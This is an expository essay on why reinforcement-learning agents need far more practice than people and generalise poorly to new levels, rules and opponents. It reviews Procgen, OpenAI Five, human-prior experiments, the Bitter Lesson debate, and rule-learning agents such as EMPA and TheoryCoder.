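New layouts should be an easier test than new opponents, because opponents search for an agent's weaknesses. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents handle new levels. The player starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can train an agent on, say, 500 levels and test it on levels from other seeds. Ordinary algorithms learn to play nearly perfectly on all levels if they train on enough of them for long enough, so an agent that does badly on new levels is not failing because the game is too hard.

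Procgen applies the same design to 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends training on 500 levels of a game, and in practice training lasts 200 million steps. That is 400,000 steps per level, or 800 attempts at each level if an attempt lasts 500 steps. Agents overfitted heavily to their training levels in most of the games, and some of the smaller gaps between training and test performance appeared only because the agent was also bad at the training levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes PPO's gaps as significant in all 16 games.

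This can happen because levels differ in their looks as well as their layout. On a fixed set of levels, an agent that has learned to jump when a certain patch of background appears can earn as much reward as one that has learned to jump over obstacles. In experiments on four other games, *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) also found a huge difference in performance between training and test levels, and concluded that the networks had linked what they saw to actions without learning the general concepts of the game.

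More levels make such shortcuts less useful. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that about 1,000 training levels are enough to close the gap in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid puzzles, while Procgen's more varied games need over 10,000. But learning from more levels usually takes more steps in total, so poor generalisation and the need for so much practice are partly the same problem.

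### New maps in Quake III

Agents trained with enough variety can beat people on maps that neither side has seen. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams each try to take the other's flag and bring it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the screen and the points on the scoreboard.

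Thirty agents learned side by side, as one another's teammates and opponents. A program generated a new map for every game, with walls, bases and flags in new places, so the agents could not rely on routes remembered from earlier games and had to learn how to find their way around unfamiliar maps. The team found that in indoor games, once an agent had found the entrances to the two bases, it mostly recalled what it had seen there.

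The researchers then held a tournament on new maps with people experienced in such games. Pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. Some of that lead came from the agents' faster reactions (258 milliseconds against 559) and better aim (80% accuracy against 48%). When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, without retraining them, the agents won less often but still more often than people.

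This is real zero-shot generalisation, and the people did worse on this test. But it took at least 200,000 training games, each on a different map, which is nearly two years of play at five minutes a game. The test maps also came from the same generator as the training maps. Maps designed by people may differ in ways that no generator produces, and the study of four games above describes this mismatch as an unsolved problem.

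The Quake agents also faced a small version of the Arena test. Two professional games testers played a fixed pair of agents over and over, talking to each other throughout. After 12 hours of practice, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6%.

### New heroes

OpenAI Five could play 17 heroes, which allow 4.9 million different line-ups for the two teams. Rerun's 7,000 years of practice amounted to about 80 million games, enough to play every line-up more than once. All 117 of Dota's heroes allow about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> line-ups, so nearly all of them would be new to an agent.

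OpenAI tried training its Dota 2 agent with more heroes. After several weeks with pools of up to 25, the agent played the new heroes at about the 95th percentile of human players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level with them before the match with the champions. OpenAI guessed that the network may have been too small, that the games may have needed better-matched opponents, or that the new heroes may have needed more time to catch up with those the agent had already mastered.

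A small experiment by Berner and colleagues seems more hopeful. They trained Dota 2 agents from scratch with hero pools of different sizes, and early training was only about 20% slower with 80 heroes than with 17. They suggest that an agent trained on the larger pool would reach a similar level with about 20% more training.

The two results are compatible, because the experiment measured something narrower than skill with 80 heroes. For a fair comparison, the team tested every agent with the same five heroes, which make up about 6% of a pool of 80 and 29% of a pool of 17. The agent trained with 80 heroes therefore had less than a quarter as much practice with each tested hero, yet it learned only slightly more slowly. Most of what an agent learns early must carry over from one hero to another, presumably skills such as moving, collecting gold and attacking buildings. A professional also has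 to know how each hero's special abilities combine with those of the others, and a test of early training measures little of that knowledge.

An agent can also lose with familiar heroes. In August 2018 OpenAI let an audience choose its agent's line-up for one game against very good human players, and they picked a terrible one. OpenAI (2018) reports that the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game, which it lost. The loss doesn't show a failure to generalise, because the agent had trained on random line-ups and judged this one correctly.

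### Carrying a network across changes in the rules

While OpenAI Five was in training, Dota 2's developer, Valve, released new versions of the game with new items, different abilities and changes to the map. OpenAI also kept changing what the agent could see and do. Restarting training each time would have taken months, so the team developed a set of methods it called surgery to avoid this, and used them more than twenty times in ten months.

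Suppose the team wants to give the agent a new input, such as the time until a monster next appears. A layer of the network multiplies its inputs $x$ by a table of weights $W$. Surgery adds columns of zeros for the new inputs $x_{\text{new}}$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

Surgery leaves the agent's output exactly as it was, so the agent plays as well as before, but the new input has no effect on its play. Only further training can move the zero weights to useful values, so the agent had to keep practising after each operation to learn what had changed.

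When the rules themselves changed, OpenAI could not guarantee mathematically that the agent would play as well as before. For some new versions of Dota, the team switched over directly, and the old policy played well enough to adapt smoothly. For other changes, it gradually raised the share of games with the new feature from zero, because a sudden change to one part of the game could make the agent play worse overall. For example, a hero who dies can pay gold to return at once, and a script had made this decision until OpenAI handed it to the network. At first, the network made the decision less well than the script. The agent then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused the option, and its general level fell.

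Surgery had limits. The hero Lich changed so much in one new version that OpenAI removed him from the pool. The agent altered by surgery also ended up weaker than Rerun, which never went through it. But even Rerun had trouble with the Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies, so an enemy can pick it up. Rerun got worse as its heroes began to use the Rapier, and improved again when OpenAI banned it. The original agent, which had met the Rapier only after months of training, coped with it.

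### How far variety helps

Besides varying the line-ups, Berner and colleagues randomised the heroes' starting strength, speed and gold, and swapped items in and out of their usual purchases, to prepare the agent for the many ways in which people play. This probably helps to explain why it won 99% of its public games. But the randomisation changed what the heroes had and where they went, and did not produce a team that refuses to fight and wins by stealth.

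Variety in training seems to protect an agent only against the kinds of change it includes. A short program can generate endless maps and levels that resemble the test. Opponents are harder to vary because no program can list all the strategies in Go. Those have to come from self-play, which produces only strategies that an agent with the same blind spots rates highly. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go were meant to add the missing variety, but each round protected the agent against little more than the attack it contained.

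Tseng and colleagues say the agents lack both diverse training and the ability to generalise efficiently from it. The second lack seems more basic to me, since a person needs to see only one ring captured to understand the danger to other rings.

### Are people judged fairly?

Human skill is also specific to familiar situations. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a board for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. With positions from real games, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. With pieces scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared. In later experiments with more players, masters kept a small advantage even with random positions. Much of a master's knowledge seems to be a large stock of patterns from ordinary chess, just as KataGo's knowledge comes from ordinary Go.

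An agent that has learned 17 heroes or one board game may not be much narrower than the people it beat, because professional players specialise too. We don't expect a Go champion to be good at StarCraft. TLO was playing a race other than his usual one when he lost to AlphaStar, and OpenAI notes that it is hard for a person to learn a new Dota hero when everyone else has mastered theirs.

The stronger evidence in people's favour is how they adapt after a change. Pelrine learned the ring attack from a set of game records, and the best team in the Arena found a winning strategy within four days, whereas KataGo needed new training to cope with each new ring. However, these examples cover only people who succeeded, and 3,164 of the 3,193 Arena teams never won a game.

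A fair comparison would put people and agents through the same change and measure how much their performance drops and how much practice they need to recover. Counting that practice in days would hide how much more the agent plays. OpenAI Five had eight days on a new version of Dota before it met the champions. At its average rate, it could play 2,000 years of Dota in that time, while a professional playing ten hours a day could play 80 hours. Berner and colleagues do not report how much of its practice the agent needed to adapt.

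## What people already know before their first game

A person who sits down at an unfamiliar video game already knows a good deal about it. They expect objects on the screen to persist and to move as wholes, and objects that look alike to behave alike. They know that ladders are for climbing and that keys open doors. They also assume that other figures have aims, so they expect that something that keeps coming closer is probably chasing them. This knowledge may explain why people learn games quickly, since it leaves them less to find out.

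Some of this knowledge may be inborn. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) cites evidence that young infants can track objects and reason about them, and that newborn chicks can tell the movement of living things from other movement. But people have to learn specific facts, such as what a key is for. Tsividis and colleagues suspect that such facts help little in games, and that people rely mostly on general assumptions about objects and an urge to explore them.

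### Hiding the clues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this knowledge helps by changing a game's appearance but not its layout or goal. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The only reward comes at the door, and any death sends the player back to the start. The team recruited 120 new players online for each version and told them only to finish as fast as they could using the arrow keys.

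| Version | What it hid from players | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | what each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures (the monster looks like a coin) | the same, with false clues instead | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | which things are objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
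| Empty space filled with platform-like textures | where one can stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | which things behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | how to use a ladder | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All the visual clues hidden together | all of the above except the use of ladders | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

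Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

The order in which players acted suggests how the knowledge helps. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. People who can see a key and a door can guess what will earn a reward before they have received one, which a deep RL agent can't do. Lake and colleagues make a similar point about Frostbite, where DQN earned points for every fresh ice floe it landed on. Without those points, it would have had to build a whole igloo by accident, whereas a person can work out that the igloo is the goal.

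Hiding which things were objects slowed players more than any other single change. Dubey and colleagues rank knowing what counts as an object first, followed by visual similarity and then the meaning and uses of particular objects. They note that babies acquire these abilities in roughly the same order, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because the version with decoys also hid what the objects were. The decoys added 3.4 minutes to the 2.5 already added by the plain blocks, while making every platform different added 2.9 minutes to a version that was already 2.9 minutes slower. These increases are fairly similar, and they come from one game.

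If the delays from hiding each of the four kinds of clue simply added up, hiding all four would have raised the time to 13.5 minutes. It took people 20, presumably because players who lose one kind of clue can rely on the others, and here there were none left. Twenty minutes is probably an underestimate, because the game stopped after half an hour and so many people gave up that the team had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many of those who finished said they could do it only by memorising the level.

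### The agent on the same versions

No deep RL agent available to the team could finish this game, so they built a smaller game in which a robot has to reach a princess. People finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. A standard deep RL algorithm had not come close to finishing after 10 million. An agent with a curiosity bonus, which is extra reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict, finished after about 4 million. MIT Technology Review (2018) converts that to 37 hours of play, though at the human players' input rate it would be 22 hours.

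The team then hid the same four kinds of clue in the small game. Plain blocks, decoys and confusing textures made no significant difference to the agent, but making every platform look different nearly doubled the number of inputs it needed. This is probably because its convolutional network applied the same pattern detectors to every part of the screen, so its designers had in effect built in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. These results are averages over only the training runs that succeeded.

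So people had been relying on what they knew, and the redrawn games were not simply harder to see. But the experiment also limits how much of people's faster learning this knowledge can explain. Hiding all the visual clues slowed people down by a factor of 11, to 20 minutes. At 3,000 inputs a minute, that is about 60,000 inputs, and the agent used 67 times as many on an easier game.

That remaining factor can't all be credited to better learning, because even in the hardest version people still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves them left and that a game has a goal. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they found their own game extremely hard to finish, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. Nobody knows how quickly an adult would learn without any relevant knowledge, and it may be impossible to test.

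Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, the team hid rewards in space that looked empty and put a princess in plain view. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Lending an agent some knowledge

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, by giving an agent knowledge and then taking it away. Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues did this in *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) with a vision-language model, a network trained on many images and accompanying text. Their agents learned grid puzzles with keys and doors, and tasks for a simulated robot arm. Like DQN, the agents stored their past steps and learned from them repeatedly. The vision-language model scored short clips of this stored play by how meaningful each looked, and the agent replayed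 the high-scoring clips more often.

This improved sample efficiency by 35–55% over earlier ways of choosing what to replay. To find out why, the team used Dubey's method to redraw the clips shown to the vision-language model, without changing anything for the agent itself. Swapping the pictures so that traps looked like goals slowed learning considerably. Replacing objects with random patterns reduced the agent's performance to that of an older method that doesn't use such knowledge. The benefit therefore came from recognising things like keys and doors.

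The benefit is small compared with a gap of hundreds or thousands of times, but the agent could use the borrowed knowledge only to choose which past experiences to learn from. It still had to find the key by chance before it could learn that keys matter.

### Manuals, videos and advice

People can also learn about a particular game from someone else. Tsividis and colleagues tested this with Frostbite by comparing players' scores in their first game.

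| Before playing | Players | Mean score in the first game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| No help, with the animals blurred | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched another player for 86 seconds | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the original manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

People who read the manual or watched the video started roughly 1,000 points ahead, a gain that took players without help about five minutes. Someone who has watched a good player might just copy the moves, but a manual has none to copy. The researchers therefore take its success as a hint that people use the information to build a model of how the game works and plan with it. The intervals around the estimates are too wide to establish that reading helps more than watching.

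Blurring the animals made no significant difference, whereas plain blocks more than doubled the time in Dubey's game. The two changes hid different things. Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams but left the water, ice floes and igloo recognisable. A real bird might be food or a danger, so recognising one helps little in a game where birds push people about. Recognising a key helps more, because keys in games do what they do anywhere else. In both studies, players could still see where the objects were.

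Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, used ten games made entirely of coloured squares. Each of 120 people played five of the games and had 15 lives to finish each game's four levels. In nine of the ten games, the median player without advice finished all four levels within ten lives. A double DQN agent, a refinement of DQN, did not finish a single level of any game in ten lives.

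The agent received the position and colour of every object directly, so it did not have to learn to see. But only the people had played a tutorial game and read that a level might end when they removed every object of some colour, reached a certain object or survived long enough. Ten lives are also so few for a DQN agent that its score of zero does not show how many it would have needed.

General knowledge alone was not enough either. Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, received similar hints about how games end, but it never completed more than one level of a game, and in seven of the ten games it usually completed none. People were not always quick. The median player completed no levels of a game that required fast planning to protect allies, and in a game about combining objects, 40% of players could not complete two levels.

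Another 40 people read a message from an earlier player before each game, which cut the median number of attempts they needed from 4 to 2.25. Advice helped most where the rules were hard to guess and least where the difficulty was in aiming and reacting. Some of it was brief because it drew on a lot of shared knowledge. For example, one player wrote that "orange is like terminator" to explain that orange squares hunt the player down. About one message in nine contained a mistake. A person who had read that some harmless green blocks were dangerous avoided them for three attempts, while others touched them about five times.

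Whoever wrote a message of advice had learned from playing as many as 15 lives, and a strict count of the reader's experience would include some of that play. Similarly, Lee Sedol had played an estimated 50,000 games of Go, but he also drew on what Silver and colleagues describe as knowledge from millions of games over thousands of years, condensed into patterns, proverbs and books. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games seem less excessive compared with that total than with Lee's games alone.

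### The dispute over starting from scratch

If people owe much of their speed to earlier knowledge, it seems odd to train agents without any. In The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018), Andrey Kurenkov asks readers to imagine learning a board game from a friend who explains the legal moves but not what they mean or how to win. After thousands of losses, they might begin to win. No sensible person would learn this way. Kurenkov thinks it is a mistake to make agents do so, and that learning from scratch is about the least sample-efficient approach possible.

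A "ladder" in Go is a chase in which one side keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, sometimes all the way across the board. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, after it had mastered much subtler parts of the game.

The best-known argument against building this knowledge into agents is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, and that this always helped for a while before general methods using far more computation overtook them. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advises against building in ideas about space, objects or other agents, because these are endlessly complex.

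AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This result doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because the two programs also had different network designs. Silver and colleagues found that two improvements to the design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

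Two other comparisons were fairer. The first was with a network of the same design, trained only to imitate human experts. That network was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. This shows that imitation alone is limited, but not that it is a bad starting point for self-play. The second comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Master also kept some handcrafted inputs from the older program, so this result does not isolate the effect of the human games either.

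These are good reasons to think that an agent can learn Go without human examples and still end up stronger, but they don't answer the complaint about sample efficiency and, if anything, support it. Silver and colleagues write that learning without human data takes "just a few more hours", but AlphaGo Zero played about 68,000 games an hour, more than Lee's estimated lifetime total. If it played at a steady rate, it needed up to 1.6 million games to overtake the imitator, which it did within 24 hours. The larger version took 21 days to pass Master, according to Discover Magazine, or about 15 million games at its average rate.

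Learning from human games also made DeepMind's StarCraft II agents far stronger with the same amount of play. Even if agents that started from scratch could have caught up, they would again have needed more experience to do so.

Sutton's argument has the same limit, because it depends on computation getting cheaper. In a game that runs on a computer, cheaper computation lets an inefficient learner play more. It doesn't give more practice to a learner that must practise against people or with a real robot. The physicist Michael Nielsen also disputes part of Sutton's history. He points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, won by massive search, as Sutton says, but also contained a great deal of expert chess knowledge.

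Marcus objects that AlphaGo Zero did not really start from nothing. Its developers gave it the exact rules, a tree search and a network shaped to fit the board. They also built in the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, so each position could serve as up to eight training examples, which reduced the experience the program needed. Marcus observes that people are surely not born knowing the rules of Go, so in this respect the program had more built in than people do. MuZero later matched AlphaZero without using the rules in its search. This weakens the objection, although MuZero kept the tree search.

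In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, a reply to Lake and colleagues, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) agree that fast learning needs prior knowledge but want agents to learn it themselves. Even in Frostbite, people use facts about igloos, cold water, polar bears, extra lives and points, and Botvinick and colleagues doubt that anyone could write all of this down for every task. They add that a programmer who writes it down is drawing on years of their own experience. Kurenkov also wants agents to bring experience from other tasks, and thinks they could still reach the same final strength. Sutton objects to knowledge that people put in by hand, but his objection doesn't cover knowledge that an agent has learned elsewhere.

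## Learning the rules of a game as explicit structure

A policy network stores what to do in each situation. People also remember what the objects in a game are and what happens when they meet. Someone who learns that red squares are deadly can use that fact on every level that contains them, however different the level looks. A policy network doesn't store such a fact separately, so how widely it applies what it has learned depends on which situations it treats as similar. Learned world models like MuZero's predict what will happen next, but their design doesn't require them to keep one rule for each kind of object.

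Some researchers think this difference explains much of why people learn faster. If they are right, an agent that learned rules explicitly should pick up new games about as quickly as people do and keep playing well when the layout changes.

### A key, a door and a hazard

Suppose a game contains a blue, a green and a red square, and the player moves a white one. One of the coloured squares is a key, which the player picks up on contact. Another is a hazard, which kills the player. The third is a door, which blocks the player until they have the key. Reaching the door with the key wins the game. There are six ways to match the colours to the roles, all equally likely at the start.

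Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after each event:

$$P(\text{rules} \mid \text{event}) \propto P(\text{event} \mid \text{rules}) \times P(\text{rules})$$

Suppose a set of rules gives an event a probability of 0.99 if it predicts that event and 0.01 if it predicts something else, to allow for mistakes. The player touches the blue square and picks it up, then touches the green square and dies.

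| Key | Door | Hazard | At the start | After touching blue | After touching green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | red | green | 16.7% | 49.0% | 98.0% |
| blue | green | red | 16.7% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| red | blue | green | 16.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| the other three together | | | 50.0% | 1.5% | 0.03% |

After two collisions, the player is 98% sure that the red square is the door, without having touched it. This holds for any arrangement of the squares. An agent that learned as AlphaGo did would only become slightly less likely to repeat the moves it had made, including picking up the key.

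The conclusion about the red square depends on knowing that exactly one square has each role. If each square could have any of the three roles regardless of the others, the same two collisions would make the player 98% sure about blue and green but leave the red square's three possible roles equally likely, so the player would have to touch it to find out.

### EMPA

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent that learns in this way. They call the approach theory-based reinforcement learning, which means learning a game's rules as an explicit causal model and then planning with it. The agent, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), expresses the rules as a short program. In simplified form, the rules of the example would look like this:

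```
player meets key                      ->  player collects key
player meets door, carrying a key     ->  door disappears
player meets hazard                   ->  player disappears
no doors left                         ->  win
no player left                        ->  loss
```

EMPA's real programs use part of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). They also describe how each kind of object moves, for example at random, in a straight line or towards another object. A collision can have any of 14 types of effect, and its outcome can depend on what the player is carrying. A game always ends when the number of a particular kind of object reaches zero. With ten kinds of object, more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> programs are possible.

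EMPA starts by treating all of these programs as equally likely. After each step, a program keeps nearly all its weight if it explains every collision that happened and predicted no others, and loses nearly all of it otherwise. EMPA doesn't have to compare 10<sup>37</sup> programs one by one, because it learns the rule for each pair of object kinds separately, and ten kinds form only 45 pairs. For collisions, it keeps only the best current rule for each pair. If an event contradicts a rule, EMPA adds the smallest condition that would explain the exception, such as requiring the player to have a key to open the door.

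EMPA also assumes that objects of the same kind always behave alike, so it can learn most of how two kinds interact from a single collision. It explores by planning routes that cause collisions it hasn't yet seen. When the player picks up something new, EMPA tests the player's collisions again, so it can discover that a door that used to block the player now opens. For each kind of object it has learned how to remove, it also tries to remove all of them, in case that wins the game.

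To plan, EMPA runs its most probable program as a simulator and searches through sequences of actions, favouring states closer to a goal. If the goal is to collect all the diamonds, for example, it ranks a state higher when fewer diamonds are left or the player is nearer to one. EMPA carries out the best plan, and plans again if the player ends up somewhere unexpected or a dangerous object nearby moves in a way it did not predict.

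### Ninety games

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games, which they made by varying 27 originals. In one game the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, and in another the player must catch butterflies before they touch all the cocoons. Each game has four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts. The team recruited 300 people to play six games each, or 20 players per game. All objects were plain coloured squares, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape.

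A learner's score was the share of a game's levels it won, multiplied by the number of levels it won per step. A learner that won half as many levels in the same number of steps would get a quarter of the score.

EMPA scored higher than people in about two-thirds of the games, and the two scores were within a factor of ten in 79 of the 90. Double DQN, the refined version of DQN, scored less than a hundredth of the human level in 67 games and less than a ten-thousandth in 22. People generally finished within 1,000 steps, whereas double DQN could use up to a million. In a game based on Zelda, where the player fetches a key while avoiding fast-moving creatures, people and EMPA could win every level within 500 steps. Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and never won the fifth. It also typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them,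 while people and EMPA needed only a few contacts.

Tsividis and colleagues point out that double DQN isn't designed to learn this fast. In its best setting, it was choosing about 99% of its actions at random after 1,000 steps, by which point most people had finished. It also started with none of the knowledge built into EMPA, so the comparison measures the combined value of that knowledge.

EMPA's speed depended on how it explored and planned, as well as on learning the rules. In one test, the team kept EMPA's rule learning but replaced its planned exploration with occasional random moves. In other tests, they removed the preferences that guide its planning. Many of these weakened versions failed about as often as double DQN. An agent that doesn't seek out new collisions may never see the events that would reveal the rules.

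In a later test on twelve games of this type, EMPA won 64% of levels, people 75% and double DQN 28% (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, *Reason to Play*, 2026).

### Breakout with a higher paddle

An agent that has learned a game's rules should play about as well when the objects are moved. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested this with Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks.

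Their program, from the company Vicarious, learns small rules called schemas. For example, if the player presses left and the space to the left of the paddle is empty, the paddle moves left. A schema applies only when all its conditions hold, and a change happens if any schema predicts it. The program looks for a simple set of schemas that explains the play it has seen, by trying to minimise

$$\frac{1}{D}\,\lvert y - f_W(X)\rvert + C\,\lvert W\rvert$$

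Each of the $D$ rows of $X$ describes an object and its surroundings at one moment, and $y$ records whether, a moment later, the object has a certain property, such as a given position. $W$ lists the conditions in every schema, and $f_W(X)$ is what the schemas predict. The first term is the share of wrong predictions, and the second penalises each extra condition. To plan, the program picks a reward that seems reachable and works backwards to the actions that would cause it.

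The schema network trained on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout. A3C, an actor-critic deep RL agent, trained on 200,000 frames of the standard version. The table shows their average scores on altered versions of the game, without further training on those versions.

| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not given | not given | 36.3 |
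| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that keeps moving | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The schema network took a list of objects as input. Giving A3C information about the objects helped in two of the four altered versions, but A3C still scored far lower, so access to this information can't explain most of the difference. However, 200,000 frames is little training for a deep RL agent, and we can't calculate A3C's generalisation gap without its score on standard Breakout.

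Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017) reports results for a version of Space Invaders with a maximum score of 50. A3C's score fell from 44.2 on the original game to 34.5 when the developers raised the player's bunkers by 3%, while the schema network's fell from 46.5 to 45.4. The scores varied a lot between games, but A3C had clearly learned to play the original well.

Kansky and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned what causes rewards. In a new version of Breakout, bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two other colours took one away. During training, the bad bricks appeared in random places. In the test, the good bricks were all on one side and the bad ones all on the other, so an agent that had learned the role of colour should have aimed at the good side. The schema network averaged 5.8 points. A3C averaged 1.6 with information about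 the objects and −3.8 without it, and in both cases showed no preference for either side.

### Structure from the network's design

EMPA and schema networks work with a language for rules that researchers designed. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without one by giving a deep RL agent a network that makes relations between objects easier to learn. Their network uses self-attention, an operation that is also central to language models:

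$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network treats each location in the processed image as a possible object and calculates three lists of numbers for it, one row each of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It compares each location's row of $Q$ with every location's row of $K$. The better two rows match, the more the second location's row of $V$ contributes to the new description of the first. Here $d$ is the length of a row of $K$, and the softmax turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. The calculation is the same for every pair of locations, however far apart, so if the network learns to connect a key with a lock in one place, the connection works wherever they appear.

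The team tested this in Box-World, a grid with coloured keys and locked boxes. A key opens a lock of the same colour, most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem. Opening the wrong box makes the level impossible to finish. The agents trained on levels that required opening at most four boxes to reach the gem.

| Test levels | Solved with self-attention | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | over 98% | under 75% |
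| Six boxes to open | over 88% | 5% |
| Eight or ten boxes to open | over 88% | 0% |
| A pairing of key and lock never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

In StarCraft II, the benefit of self-attention was less clear. The team trained agents on seven mini-games, each isolating one part of the full game, such as collecting minerals or fighting a particular enemy. The agent with self-attention scored higher than a human grandmaster in four of them. But an otherwise similar agent without self-attention scored almost as high in most. At collecting mineral shards, for example, the agent with self-attention scored 196, the one without it 187, and the grandmaster 177. Self-attention made a large difference in only one mini-game, a battle against two types of enemy, where it raised the score from 602 to 736. Most of the improvement over earlier agents must therefore have come from other changes, such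 as a better learning algorithm and longer training.

Zambaldi and colleagues also took agents that had learned to collect minerals with two soldiers and tested them with a different number of soldiers. An agent that represented soldiers as separate units should have adapted easily. Some training runs with self-attention did well, but the results varied a lot, and the advantage of self-attention shrank with larger networks.

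Self-attention didn't make learning fast either. The StarCraft II agents that used it trained for ten billion steps, and AlphaStar, which applied it to its list of units, still practised for about 1,100 years per agent. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a vision transformer, which also uses self-attention, and it still lost to the ring attack.

### Programs instead of a fixed list of rules

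VGDL can describe little more than collisions between two objects. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with Python, a general programming language. No agent could search all possible Python programs, so the paper's agent, TheoryCoder, has a language model write one.

TheoryCoder begins with up to ten random moves. The language model GPT-4o receives the results, along with a description of the game in words, and writes a program that predicts what each move will do. TheoryCoder then uses the program to make a plan and tries the plan in the game. If the game doesn't behave as predicted, GPT-4o receives the prediction and the actual result and corrects the program. If this doesn't solve the problem, TheoryCoder tries other actions to find out what the program is missing.

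One of the test games was Baba Is You, a puzzle in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Forming the sentence "rock is flag" turns every rock into a flag. TheoryCoder's program did not predict this, and GPT-4o added it after one failed attempt. Another level depended on the rule that a rock pushed into goop disappears along with the goop. GPT-4o needed four corrections to get this right, one of which was irrelevant.

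TheoryCoder solved all 39 levels of four games, including two games where EMPA had done badly, with only 11 calls to GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which had to choose the moves itself, solved 22 levels with 132 calls. Without any changes, the program TheoryCoder learned for Baba Is You also solved all 40 levels of another version of the game.

Ahmed and colleagues measure sample efficiency by the number of calls to the language model, which doesn't show how much the agent plays. GPT-4o's training data probably also included descriptions of Sokoban and Baba Is You, so it didn't have to discover all their rules from ten random moves. And o1 dates from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about current models.

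The researchers also gave TheoryCoder a set of general steps for each game, such as "push a box into a hole". It plans with these steps before working out individual moves, which cut planning time on one Sokoban level from 150 seconds to 0.4. But someone has to write new steps for every type of game.

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, which has the language model write the steps as well. It learned to pick up a key on one level and to unlock a door on the next, using about 42,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes). It then used 2,000 to 2,500 tokens on each of three larger levels that combined these skills, and solved two of them. A version that started afresh each time used about 45,000 tokens per level.

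TheoryCoder-2 can be brittle. When the game labelled doors "open_door" or "closed_door", the agent wrongly assumed that a door disappears when it opens. The agent stopped making this mistake when the researchers listed being closed as a property of the door.

### Which rules people and agents find hard

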